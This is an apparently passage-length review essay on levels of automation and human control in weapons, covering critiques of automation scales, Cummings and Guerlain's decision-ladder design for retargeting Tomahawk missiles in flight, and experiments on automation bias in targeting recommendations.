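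Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) keep a slightly modified version of the five levels but do not choose one for all weapons. They propose if-then rules that determine the level of human control the law requires for each use of a weapon, based on facts such as where it will operate and how it performs its tasks. Under these rules, a ship's defence against missiles over open sea and a drone above a town could require different levels.

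### What a single number leaves out

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, cites a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had begun by using a simple hierarchy of cockpit automation levels in daily operations. The hierarchy caused problems because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which have no natural order. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

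Engineers who automate oil drilling were no more enthusiastic. Their technical group had reviewed the scales over five or six meetings. At a workshop in 2014, a speaker from the group asked whether anyone found the idea useful, and nobody said yes.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, who study teamwork between people and robots, raise a more basic objection, that people and machines depend on each other while they work and a number recording who does what leaves this out. Two missile batteries might both be at level 5, even though one crew can see why the computer proposes a target, tell it that an air corridor has closed and watch it recalculate, while the other crew sees a symbol and a button. According to Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, their method, co-active design, defines the automation by its interaction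 with people and uses an analysis of interdependence to decide what to automate.

The objection applies to the four-stage model too, because automation at one stage can change how well people supervise automation at another. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) describes an air traffic control simulation in which participants had both highlighting of aircraft and a more highly automated aid. They were worse at detecting failures of the second aid when the highlighting also failed, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look. The crew of a missile console that highlights suspicious tracks and recommends targets could miss bad recommendations for the same reason, and testing each stage separately would not reveal the problem.

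In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so more of one does not have to mean less of the other. A land mine is low on both. Airbags and defensive weapons combine high automation with little human control because nobody has time to intervene. A surgical robot can be high on both, since its automation lets the surgeon cut more precisely. For complex and poorly understood tasks, he wants designers to aim for high automation and high control together. He also quotes a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as the scientific basis for a development plan.

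The distinction is useful for the early stages of an engagement. Better radar processing and a well-designed display can increase the crew's control by giving them more information when they decide. At launch, though, the trade-off between automation and human control returns, because firing either requires the operator's consent or does not.

Shneiderman also thinks that the scale implies full automation is the goal. Sheridan's group did not intend this, though many readers may have taken it that way. In the late 1970s, the group thought completely autonomous undersea robots were beyond what engineers could then build, and wanted people to keep the higher-level planning. Sheridan said in 2000 that others had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

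Shneiderman's two dimensions now appear in general guidance. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) repeats them and warns designers about both over-automation and over-control, which means too much human control and too little automation. The invented battery's first design was over-controlled because it required eight separate approvals in a minute.

### Whether the predictions hold for trained crews

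Even a crude scale would help designers if moving up it had predictable effects. The main prediction, called the "lumberjack effect", is that a higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but worsen performance when it fails, because the operator has lost situation awareness. The name comes from the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. DOA rises when a computer does more within a stage or takes over later stages. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, report that their earlier analysis of 18 experiments supported both halves of the prediction.

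Jamieson and Skraaning found that only four of those 18 experiments had used participants other than students. Routine performance rose with automation in the study of airline pilots and fell in a study of military personnel working outside their specialities. The other two studies, one of air traffic controllers and one of active-duty military personnel, showed no trend. These results give little support for a design rule, but they don't refute one either, because the comparison ranked results by statistical significance and a small experiment could have missed a real effect.

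Jamieson and Skraaning also tested the prediction in an experiment of their own. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), crews of licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a plant's control room, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer assistance. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

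Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning had not originally planned it as one, and it had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The researchers measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, but a person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators also reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because performance did not change.

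Another of their objections, and the one that matters most for weapons, is that the failure in the simulator was in a valve, while the computer assisting the crew kept working. The equivalent in a missile battery is a console that still makes correct recommendations after a launcher jams. A designer who wants to prevent attacks on friendly aircraft is more worried about a console that recommends the wrong target. A false radar track falls between the two, since the software works as intended, but on bad data.

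The nuclear experiment therefore does not show how a trained missile crew would cope with wrong advice. Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 experiments included few real operators in realistic settings, and they call the lumberjack effect's relevance to such settings an open question. For now, a weapon designer should treat the effect as a hypothesis to test with the crews who will use the system.

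### The case for keeping the scales

David Kaber, Endsley's co-author on the 1999 scale, opened a debate about levels of automation in a special issue of a human factors journal in 2018. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists criticisms he discussed, including that the levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and may not address the right design question. Kaber did not deny the problems, but proposed adding to each level a description of how people perform under it, both normally and when something goes wrong.

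Jamieson and Skraaning attribute two further arguments to him: the scales are handy, and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. They reply that a tool that predicts poorly isn't handy in safety-critical work, and that the lack of a substitute is no reason to keep a bad theory. They also doubt that finer levels would help, because the necessary data on human performance mostly do not exist, and one researcher warned in 1985 that they probably never would. These arguments are persuasive against using a level to forecast how a crew will perform, but less so against a designer who only wants to lay out the alternatives before testing them.

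In 2019 Kaber proposed using levels of automation alongside other design methods. Designers would start with levels at the concept stage, to identify feasible ways of dividing the work and make a first estimate of the results. During detailed design they would consider his more descriptive levels, with fuller projections of the results, and add co-active design and other methods. Co-active design would continue into prototype testing. Once the system was in service, researchers would study how operators had adapted to it.

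Other defenders took similar positions. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley kept the level of automation as one variable in a broader model that also covers the interface. Sheridan, more doubtful than either, suggested in a comment quoted by EE World that a science of function allocation may be unachievable and that the design of large systems will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

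The disagreement has continued. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that traditional allocation frameworks work poorly for highly autonomous systems and that rigid roles can make a system less flexible. But *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) draws on both the four-stage model and Shneiderman's argument to distinguish the degree of automation from the degree of human control. *The generative paradox* (2026) extends the older concern with skill loss by proposing to judge a division of work partly by the abilities that people gain or keep by doing it.

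*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) offers a more precise way to define levels of automation in human cyber-physical systems (HCPS), in which people and software jointly control physical equipment. Each level becomes a design variant, defined by the actions that the automation may control. A mathematical procedure called reactive synthesis then tests whether that variant can achieve its objectives safely, given a model of how the human behaves. For a missile battery, the designer might compare a variant that can launch with one that can only recommend, and require that neither engage a track in a civil air corridor. The result would be only as good as the model of the crew, which depends on data about real operators.

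Cummings, who had used the ten levels to compare missile-planning displays, was among the sceptics in 2018. According to Kaber's summary, she thought levels were useful for classifying systems but not for designing them. She preferred to start from Rasmussen's distinction between skills, rules and knowledge, and added expertise and the situation's uncertainty. On this view, a designer would first ask how much uncertainty a task involves and whether the automation has the expertise to cope with it.

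## Choosing what to automate when redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight

Cummings had taken much the same approach about 15 years earlier in design work on a real weapon, the Tomahawk cruise missile, which ships and submarines can fire at a target about 1,000 miles away. Operators could not redirect older Tomahawks after launch. The Navy wanted a new version, the Tactical Tomahawk, that an operator could send to a different target in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain explain how they decided which parts of that job to automate.

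### A job that nobody had done before

In a strike, forces launch missiles and other weapons within a set period for a common objective. The Navy foresaw strikes with as many as 128 Tomahawks. Some would fly to targets that planners had chosen beforehand. Others might circle overhead, available for emergent targets, which appear after launch. Cummings and Guerlain's example is an enemy anti-aircraft launcher whose position is unknown until it starts transmitting.

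The operator then has to pick one of the missiles already in the air. Most choices involve a tradeoff. Redirecting a missile from a bridge to the launcher, for example, leaves the bridge standing unless another missile takes over. Waiting can also rule out some missiles, because one that could reach the launcher now may be unable to reach it in ten minutes.

Designers normally watch people do a job and ask them how they make decisions. Cummings and Guerlain (2003) explain in *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* that this was impossible for redirecting missiles in flight, because the Navy needed a new system of human control and had no existing one to study. By contrast, the experts whom Cook and Smallman later interviewed about future drones had worked with current ones. The Tomahawk designers had to work out from the task itself what an operator or computer would need to know.

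### Climbing the ladder

They used the decision ladder, a diagram Rasmussen introduced in 1976. It breaks a decision into activities, such as searching or comparing. Each activity leads to a knowledge state, which is what the decision-maker knows after completing it. The left side of the ladder goes up through the analysis of the situation, the top is the judgement, and the right side goes down through the steps that carry out the decision. The designer draws the whole ladder before deciding whether a person or a computer will do each step.

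The Tomahawk ladder begins when the operator is alerted to an emergent target. The operator looks at which missiles are heading for which targets and learns the physical limits on changing those pairings. The operator then identifies the candidate missiles, which are those that could reach the new target and be effective against it, but does not yet know which one to use.

At the top of the ladder, the operator predicts the consequences of redirecting each candidate missile and evaluates the options. The operator should then know the likely outcome, the trade-offs between missiles and targets, and how the changed plan compares with the goal of the strike. Cummings and Guerlain draw a circular arrow here because the operator may repeat these steps several times, since looking closely at one missile can reveal a drawback that makes another more attractive.

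The way down is more mechanical. The operator specifies which missile will go to the new target, then works out the retargeting procedure and carries it out.

Researchers had mainly drawn decision ladders for existing systems, so, as Elix and Naikar (2008) point out, nobody had defined a strategy for drawing one for a future system. The Tomahawk ladder was therefore a reasoned proposal about how people would make the decision, and the designers had no real decisions to check it against.

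### What a shortcut hides

People don't always go through every step. An expert may recognise a familiar situation and go straight to a solution. A superior may also order the operator to use a specific missile, and then the operator only has to carry out the procedure.

Cummings and Guerlain's contribution was to treat automation as another kind of shortcut. When a computer performs several steps and shows only the result, the operator reaches a later rung without the knowledge that the earlier ones would have given. Their revised ladder marks several places where this could happen. The table below includes the superior's order for comparison.

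| Shortcut | What the operator skips | What the operator may not know |
|---|---|---|
| A superior orders a specific missile | The search and the comparison | Why the superior chose that missile |
| The computer finds the candidates (level 7) | The search | Nothing that a later step requires, in Cummings and Guerlain's judgement |
| The computer recommends missiles (drawn as level 4) | Much of the prediction and comparison | The likely outcome and what the strike gives up elsewhere |
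| The computer carries out its choice after approval or unless vetoed (levels 5 and 6) | Much of the reasoning behind the choice | Whether the missile is the right one |
| The computer does everything (level 10) | The whole ladder | That a decision is under way, and all the reasons for it |

Finding the candidate missiles is a good task for a computer. It requires checking whether each missile has enough fuel, the correct warhead and enough time to reach the target. These checks follow fixed rules, and doing them by hand for 128 missiles would overwhelm an operator. Cummings and Guerlain therefore recommend at least level 7, at which the computer completes the search and always reports the result. The operator loses little by not doing the search, because knowing how far short of fuel a rejected missile was doesn't help in choosing among the candidates.

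The search could still exclude usable missiles. A commander might accept the risk of using a missile that narrowly fails the fuel rule, and an out-of-date fuel reading could rule out a good missile. The display that Cummings and Guerlain designed shows an excluded pairing as an empty cell, without giving a reason. Level 7 is reasonable here, but it would be safer if operators could ask why a cell is empty.

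Choosing among the candidate missiles differs from finding them because "best" has no fixed meaning. It could mean the missile that arrives first, the one whose original target matters least, or the one that leaves the most useful reserve. The best choice may also depend on information the algorithm doesn't have. Cummings and Guerlain give the examples of an intelligence agency expecting another target to appear soon and a missile's communications deteriorating. In Rasmussen's terms, the search is rule-based and the choice is knowledge-based. Cummings and Guerlain consider automation at level 6 or higher unsuitable for the choice, which rules out veto mode. They also warn that automation bias could affect approval mode, because an operator who hasn't compared the candidates has little basis for rejecting the one the computer recommends.

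They base their broader claim on this contrast between the search and the choice. In the abstract, they call "recognizing where automation should not be used" an equally important result of the analysis. Later they suggest that it may be an even more important use of the ladder than finding tasks to automate. They argue that the ladder labels each knowledge state, so a designer can see which ones a proposed shortcut would remove.

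This is an advantage over a level number, but the designer still has to know the work well enough to see what information the computer will lack. The ladder doesn't show that an intelligence agency might call about a second target. Cummings and Guerlain had to think of that themselves, and a designer who didn't might have concluded that the choice was as safe to automate as the search.

### Five missiles and two launchers

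An invented example shows why the two tasks differ. An enemy launcher starts transmitting, and the operator expects it to drive away in 20 minutes. Destroying it requires a warhead with a single large charge. Five missiles are in the air.

| Missile | Current assignment | Warhead | Fuel left | Flight time to launcher | Result of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Circling, no target | Single charge | 70 minutes | 8 minutes | Candidate |
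| B | Runway | Bomblets | 50 minutes | 9 minutes | Wrong warhead |
| C | Bridge | Single charge | 12 minutes | 16 minutes | Not enough fuel |
| D | Warehouse, low priority | Single charge | 25 minutes | 15 minutes | Candidate |
| E | Command post, high priority | Single charge | 30 minutes | 18 minutes | Candidate |

The computer removes B and C, and no sensible operator would object. It then ranks the other three by arrival time and by the importance of the target that would lose its missile. A ranks first because it arrives soonest and has no other target, followed by D and then E.

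Headquarters then telephones to say that a second launcher will probably appear in about 40 minutes, in a valley ten minutes' flight from where A is circling. A missile would need 50 minutes of fuel to wait for the launcher and reach it, and only A, of the three candidates, has enough. The operator therefore sends D to the first launcher and keeps A in reserve. The first launcher survives seven minutes longer and no missile hits the warehouse, but the operator can now attack both launchers.

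The computer's ranking was correct for the information it had. A better program could have a field for expected targets, or extract them from incoming messages, and would then put D first. Someone would still have to judge whether the report was reliable enough to justify giving up the warehouse. If the second launcher never appeared, A would have been the better choice. An operator who saw only a recommendation to use A might forget that the telephone call mattered and approve it.

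### An experiment on paper

The ladder did not settle how much the computer should help with the choice. Before building a full simulation, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer's recommendations would improve decisions. They recruited 70 undergraduates from a University of Virginia class on human-machine interfaces and trained them for about an hour and a half, including six practice sessions. Six students failed a quiz on reading the display, leaving 64.

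The display was a printed table called a decision matrix. Each row represented a missile the operator could redirect, and each column represented a target. A shaded cell marked a missile's current target. A time in parentheses meant the missile could switch to that target and showed how long the operator had left to decide, while an empty cell meant it couldn't switch. The emergent target's column was red.

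Each student made one decision with the matrix alone and one with a version that also ranked three possible missiles. That version showed a circle next to each candidate, shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. The ranking algorithm used time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and the missile's ability to keep circling. The students heard a description of the situation, looked at a map on a screen and circled their answer on paper while classmates timed them with stopwatches. For half the students, the scenario with the ranking also included intelligence that the algorithm couldn't use, which made its top recommendation wrong. The researchers varied the order of the trials so practice wouldn't favour one version.

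The students decided faster with the ranking, and a difference this large would be very unlikely if the ranking had no effect on speed (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001). The ranking accounted for about 37% of the variation in decision time that remained after setting aside the other factors in the analysis (partial eta squared = .374). Cummings and Guerlain do not report how many seconds it saved.

Having the ranking didn't significantly affect whether students chose the correct missile (p = .222). But among students who had the ranking, those with wrong advice gave significantly fewer correct answers than those with right advice (p = .024). Wrong advice didn't significantly change their decision times, which might have been longer if many students had noticed the conflict and stopped to resolve it.

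Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the ranking appeared to create a bias and that designers should change it or leave it out. They acknowledged that the accuracy results did not establish cause and effect.

### How far the results go

The overall accuracy result offers limited reassurance because half of the rankings were right and half were wrong. The right rankings could have improved accuracy about as much as the wrong ones reduced it, leaving the average almost unchanged. The result also depends on that proportion. An aid in actual use that was wrong once in 50 decisions might improve average accuracy, but that one mistake could still be disastrous.

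There is also a problem with the statistical test. Cummings and Guerlain used McNemar's test for both accuracy comparisons. It is designed for paired yes-or-no results, such as the same student's answers with and without the ranking. It counts the students who were right in only one condition and checks whether they divide evenly between the two. The test therefore suits the first comparison.

The second comparison was apparently between two separate groups of 32 students, since each student used the ranking once, with either right or wrong advice. The 62 in F(1,62) fits this reading, because it equals 64 students minus two groups. A chi-squared test or Fisher's exact test would have suited separate groups better.

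Cummings and Guerlain show the numbers of right and wrong answers only in a bar chart. Suppose that 28 of 32 students were right after good advice and 20 of 32 after bad advice. An ordinary chi-squared test on these invented counts gives a p-value of about .02. A difference of roughly eight students could therefore still be significant under a different test, but the reported p = .024 is not a dependable measure of the evidence.

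A more serious difficulty, which even a perfect test would not solve, is that the students with wrong advice also had to consider an extra piece of intelligence, which was what made the advice wrong. That intelligence may have made their problem harder even without a ranking. To separate its effect from that of the advice, researchers would need to give the same intelligence to people with and without the ranking and compare their answers. Cummings and Guerlain report no such comparison. The experiment shows that students often failed to correct wrong advice, which is worrying, but not that they would have done better with no advice.

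Each student also made only two decisions, too few to learn when to distrust the ranking. An operator who had used it for months might have learned to check it against intelligence reports, or might have stopped checking. To defend the use of paper, Cummings and Guerlain cite a study of websites that found similar usability results from paper and computer prototypes, but on a working missile display, the remaining times would count down while the operator was thinking.

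Using students was reasonable when no operators existed, but trained crews may see the risks differently. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, asked 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission, where 8 was the most harmful. An incomplete understanding of the system averaged 6.9, while automation bias averaged 3.0, the second lowest. These rankings were opinions, not measurements of behaviour, and people who accept wrong advice without noticing are unlikely to report it as a problem. Still, they are a reason to consider whether better training in how the computer reaches its advice would help as much as removing the advice.

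The level numbers in the manuscript are also confusing. Cummings and Guerlain say the experiment compares level 1 with level 2, and they equate level 2 with recommendations. But on the condensed ten-level scale they use, level 2 still means a complete list, and recommendations begin at higher levels. Earlier in the manuscript, they use a recommendation of the best three missiles as an example of level 4.

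On that scale, the ranked version belongs at level 3, or close to level 4 because a black circle marks one missile as the best. The unranked matrix isn't really level 1 either, since the computer has already found every feasible missile. Cummings and colleagues later put the more detailed of their two missile-matching displays, which resembles this matrix, at level 2. A designer who took the labels literally might conclude that a full list of options had misled the students, when the suspect advice appeared only in the other version.

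### Leaving the choice unranked

For the full simulation, Cummings and Guerlain chose level 7 for finding candidate missiles and what they called level 1 for selecting one. The computer would fill in the cells of the matrix, and the operator would choose without a recommendation. They planned to reconsider whether the computer should make recommendations after seeing how people made decisions with the simulation.

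This was a sensible provisional choice, even though the experiment was weak. The ranking had made the students faster but had not been shown to make them more accurate, and a wrong decision could send a missile to the wrong place. Several decision windows in the sample matrix last six to ten minutes, so speed matters less than it does in an air defence battery with a minute to deal with eight incoming missiles.

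In a later study, *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) tested 42 students with and without the matrix while they supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. The study confirmed that the matrix was useful, but could not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. So a computer can help with a decision by organising the facts, without recommending an option.

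Other parts of the console can distract operators from a decision that the designer has deliberately left to them. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes a simulation in which 42 Navy participants used the matrix beside a map and a chat window. Although participants were repeatedly told to put retargeting first, many kept answering chat messages while an urgent retargeting decision was pending. These participants tended to have lower overall scores.

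An earlier prototype from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory did rank options. LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues described it in 1995 in *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management*. If a missile failed and left a target without enough coverage, the computer listed possible remedies. It ranked a remedy higher if it launched no backup missiles, diverted few missiles already in flight, and took those missiles from low-priority targets.

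The first version of the prototype acted on a recommendation only if the operator approved it. The team then added a manual mode with no recommendations, and planned a veto mode and a fully automatic one. They also thought the mode could depend on the situation. For example, the computer might recover from a missile failure unless the operator objected, but need approval for any other change.

Cummings and Guerlain's students had to find one missile for one new target. In LoPresto and colleagues' 1995 prototype, by contrast, diverting a missile could leave its old target uncovered, which might require a second diversion and then a third. A matrix of single pairings would not show such a chain clearly. LoPresto's team expected a real strike to have far more options than their demonstration, so an operator without computer help might never find a good one. The case for an unranked choice is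 therefore strongest when the filter leaves only a few candidates.

The earlier team did worry that an operator might mistake a recommended action on the map for the actual state of the strike, so they put recommendations in separate windows. They showed the prototype to prospective operators, who saw potential benefits, but the team did not report testing what happened when the ranking was wrong.

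### What the Navy put to sea

Cummings and Guerlain's manuscript is marked "In review" for *Cognition, Technology, and Work*, but no journal appears to have published it under that title. It is better treated as a detailed account of a design decision than as an established finding. Their related 2003 conference paper, *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum*, covers the problem of designing for a job that has no existing users.

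*Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet* (Druce, Grebe and Brewer, 2018) dates the missile's initial operational capability to September 2004. In a 2006 test, controllers outside the ship supplied targeting information that redirected a missile in flight. In January 2015, a Tomahawk intercepted a moving ship after a third party sent the missile a series of updated aimpoints.

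The shipboard console is part of the Tactical Tomahawk Weapons Control System. Urioste (2004) wrote about it for the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in *Tomahawk Cruise Missile Control*. Surface ships had four consoles, and the company wanted them to be easy enough for sailors not long out of high school to use. In a test aboard the destroyer USS Stethem, the crew redirected several simulated missiles at the same time.

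A more detailed account came from Lieutenant Byrnes, the ship's strike warfare officer, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Note Sea Power 21 Impact Tactical Tomahawks Joint Arena* (2005). A controller could ask a missile for its distance and time to target, its estimated probability of a kill and the results of its self-tests. These helped to determine whether the missile was a good candidate for redirection. The controller could then choose among three main kinds of order:

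- A flex order switched the missile to an alternative that planners had prepared before launch. The U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021) puts the number of stored alternative targets at 15.
- A retarget order gave the missile a newly planned route and target.
- An aimpoint update sent the missile straight to new coordinates, without regard for threats, terrain height or airspace restrictions on the way.

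These orders divide the work differently. Planners do much of the thinking for a flex order before launch, so the controller mainly needs to know whether their assumptions still hold. An aimpoint update saves planning time, but whoever orders it needs to know what lies along the direct path. Cummings and Guerlain's ladder doesn't show this as a separate knowledge state, although the missile could be lost if the person ordering the update lacks that knowledge.

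Byrnes also wrote that controllers sent these orders when directed by a tasking authority. If that authority names the missile as well as the target, the controller takes the human shortcut on the ladder, and someone else makes the difficult comparison. The authority's staff would then need the matrix at least as much as the controller does. In another of Byrnes's scenarios, however, the firing ship chooses which missile to redirect, picking a circling one with a less important target.

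Neither Byrnes nor Urioste mentions a computer ranking of candidate missiles, so it is unclear whether the Navy adopted Cummings and Guerlain's advice, rejected it or reached a similar design for other reasons. C4ISRNET's *Tomahawks get faster processors, better flight paths* (2017) reported that Tomahawk control systems had historically been difficult to use. According to NAVAIR's *Navy modernizes Tomahawk Weapons Control System*, an upgrade after more than a decade of service simplified the interface to streamline the work and reduce the chance of human error.

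## What experiments show about computer recommendations in targeting tasks

The students in Cummings and Guerlain's experiment made more mistakes when the computer's ranking was wrong, but the experiment couldn't show whether they would have done better without a ranking. Other researchers have included that comparison or have studied what people do when a computer disagrees with them. Their participants range from students and online volunteers to pilots and West Point cadets.

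### Twelve pilots and the decision to fire

Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, studied weapon release, the last step of an attack. Twelve pilots, whose flying experience ranged from just under 100 to 5,500 hours, did three tasks at once in a simulator. They steered along a path drawn on the display, reset any of five lights and four gauges that showed a fault, and searched the ground for targets. Each target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and each shape required a different weapon.

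The pilots steered and watched the gauges themselves in every trial, so only the targeting job changed. In the manual trials, they found and identified each target, chose the weapon and fired it. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot had to release the weapon, as in approval mode. With full automation, the computer also fired. Each pilot alternated between three four-minute manual trials and two six-minute automated trials, one with each kind of automation. About one target appeared per minute. Hancock had the computer choose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial.

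Pilots took an average of 3.81 seconds to respond to a faulty light or gauge under full automation and 3.28 seconds under partial automation. Hancock suggests that they were slower under full automation because the computer could fire at any moment, so pilots who felt responsible for the shot had to keep watching the targeting display. Under partial automation, they could look away because the computer would not fire without their approval. Automating the final step can therefore make a task demand more attention, even though the pilot has less to do.

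Hancock's graph and conclusions rank full automation best for steering, partial automation second and manual targeting last. However, the average steering errors printed in the text are 1.19 for the manual trials and 1.37 for the automated ones, which would make manual targeting the best condition. These two averages may have been swapped. The differences between partial and full automation were only just statistically significant. With 12 pilots, the test statistic has to exceed 2.20, and it was 2.28 for the gauges and 2.25 for steering.

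Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release and that objective performance supports this. But a half-second advantage in a side task is weak support for that conclusion, especially if steering got worse. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether a pilot's consent prevents wrong shots. Under full automation, Hancock did not measure the pilots' own targeting and only asked them how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed. They answered accurately with one exception, so they had nearly always noticed the wrong weapon. But they knew the question was coming and had to stay alert for only six minutes.

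### Showing the facts or recommending an action

Approval mode protects against a wrong shot only if the operator can recognise one. Three older experiments tested whether this ability depends on what the computer shows. They compared status displays, which describe the situation, with displays that recommend what to do.

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, gave students an air defence task in which they identified aircraft and decided whether to engage. One group saw status information about each aircraft, another saw a recommended identification, a third saw both, and a fourth had no aid. All three kinds of aid helped when they were accurate. When the aid was wrong, performance declined least among students who saw only status information.

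Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a similar pattern among professionals, though in a task without weapons. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a display giving commands for dealing with it. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots handled the ice worse than those with no aid. The loss was greater with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. This is stronger evidence than the Tomahawk experiment because comparison with the unaided group shows that wrong advice did harm rather than just failing to help.

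Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, studied the task most similar to assigning missiles. Their 18 participants decided which friendly unit should fire at which enemy target. One aid only organised the relevant information. Three others recommended decisions, ranging from a ranked list to a single best choice. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

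Participants worked faster with correct aids than by hand. At 80% reliability, errors in the three recommending aids reduced accuracy more than errors in the information display did. At 60% reliability, errors in either kind of aid reduced accuracy. An information display is therefore safer only if its facts are mostly right, because an operator who reasons carefully from false radar tracks can still pick the wrong target.

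The difference probably arises because a recommendation lets the operator skip comparing the facts, a shortcut that Cummings and Guerlain described. A recommendation also contains a value judgement that the operator may not share. Two officers who agree that a track has a 70% chance of being hostile could still disagree about firing, because one is more worried about the port and the other about the airliners. A computer's recommendation to fire depends on the priorities its programmers gave to those two risks.

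All three experiments were among the 18 that Wickens and colleagues had combined to test the lumberjack effect. For each experiment, the analysts calculated a score between −1 and +1, where +1 meant performance consistently rose with the degree of automation and −1 meant it consistently fell. The scores averaged +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it stopped and people had to do the task by hand.

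Both trends were stronger, with averages of +0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared aids for understanding a situation with aids for choosing an action. The analysts inferred that the main danger begins when a computer starts to choose actions, and that people who may have to take over should keep some part in the choice.

This fits the advice to prefer status displays, but the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears. Only two of the six experiments measured what happened when people returned to manual work, and the three described above were not among them. Those three tested a different failure, in which the aid keeps running but gives wrong answers. For a missile crew, that failure is often more dangerous, because a crew facing a blank screen at least knows it has lost the aid.

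### Following advice that is wrong

Researchers who study automation bias distinguish errors of omission, in which the operator misses something because the computer gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation.

An often-cited figure for errors of commission comes from a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people watched gauges while doing a tracking task. According to Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, 39 of 40 participants with an automated aid made such errors, although they could have checked the aid against other indicators. Cummings takes this to mean that they almost always followed wrong directives. A later review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) put the error rate at about 65%. Both figures can be right if nearly everyone followed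 at least one wrong directive but people resisted about a third of the wrong directives overall. The lower figure, which is still high, is the better guide to how often an operator would accept a given piece of bad advice.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested recommendations about lethal force. Participants briefly saw a series of pictures, each marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one picture again without its mark, and had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian and whether to attack. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their minds. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement gave no information about the right answer.

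Participants nevertheless reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed, which made them considerably less accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that someone identifies 70% of the pictures correctly and reverses 60% of the answers that the robot disputes, whether or not they were right. Out of 100 disputed answers, 28 correct ones stay correct and 18 wrong ones become correct, for a total of 46, fewer than the 50 expected from random guessing.

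The robot's appearance had little effect on trust. In the first experiment, participants trusted a physical robot no more than one on a screen. In the second, they trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots only modestly more than the least humanlike. A designer therefore can't expect to prevent overtrust by making a console look more like a machine.

The experiment made the robot's advice hard to resist, though. The mark had disappeared from the picture, so participants had only a fading memory to compare with the advice, and they had no reason to suspect that the robot was guessing. Changing one's mind is sensible if the other party probably saw better. An air defence operator can usually check the track on the screen again. The experiment is most relevant when checking is impossible, such as when a drone's video link drops out just before a strike.

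Other results suggest too little trust. In *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?*, participants had 20 seconds to respond to each of 54 directives about whether to engage a target. The directives came from a person, a robot or a computer, and the researchers warned participants that the directives might be wrong. Army participants preferred instructions from a person. Accuracy and situation awareness were lower with directives from the computer. This isn't clear evidence of automation bias, because less experienced participants ignored every directive and fired as they saw fit, and disregarding good advice can also reduce accuracy.

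In a 2025 field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on ethical military decisions from either a robot or a person. Those advised by the robot often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, even when they agreed with its advice. None described following the advice blindly. One found the robot useful for intelligence but did not particularly trust its advice.

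People's accounts of their reasons are weak evidence of how advice affected them, because someone who has absorbed a suggestion may sincerely present it as their own reasoning. Still, the contrast with Holbrook and colleagues' participants is plausible. People may defer to a computer about what a photograph shows but refuse to defer to it about whether killing is justified. If so, the main risk in a targeting system is misidentification, since an operator who insists on making the moral decision personally may make it about a target the computer has already mislabelled.

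### Cadets compared with the public

Most of these experiments are too small to show who is likely to trust a computer too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers also varied their description of the adviser's competence.

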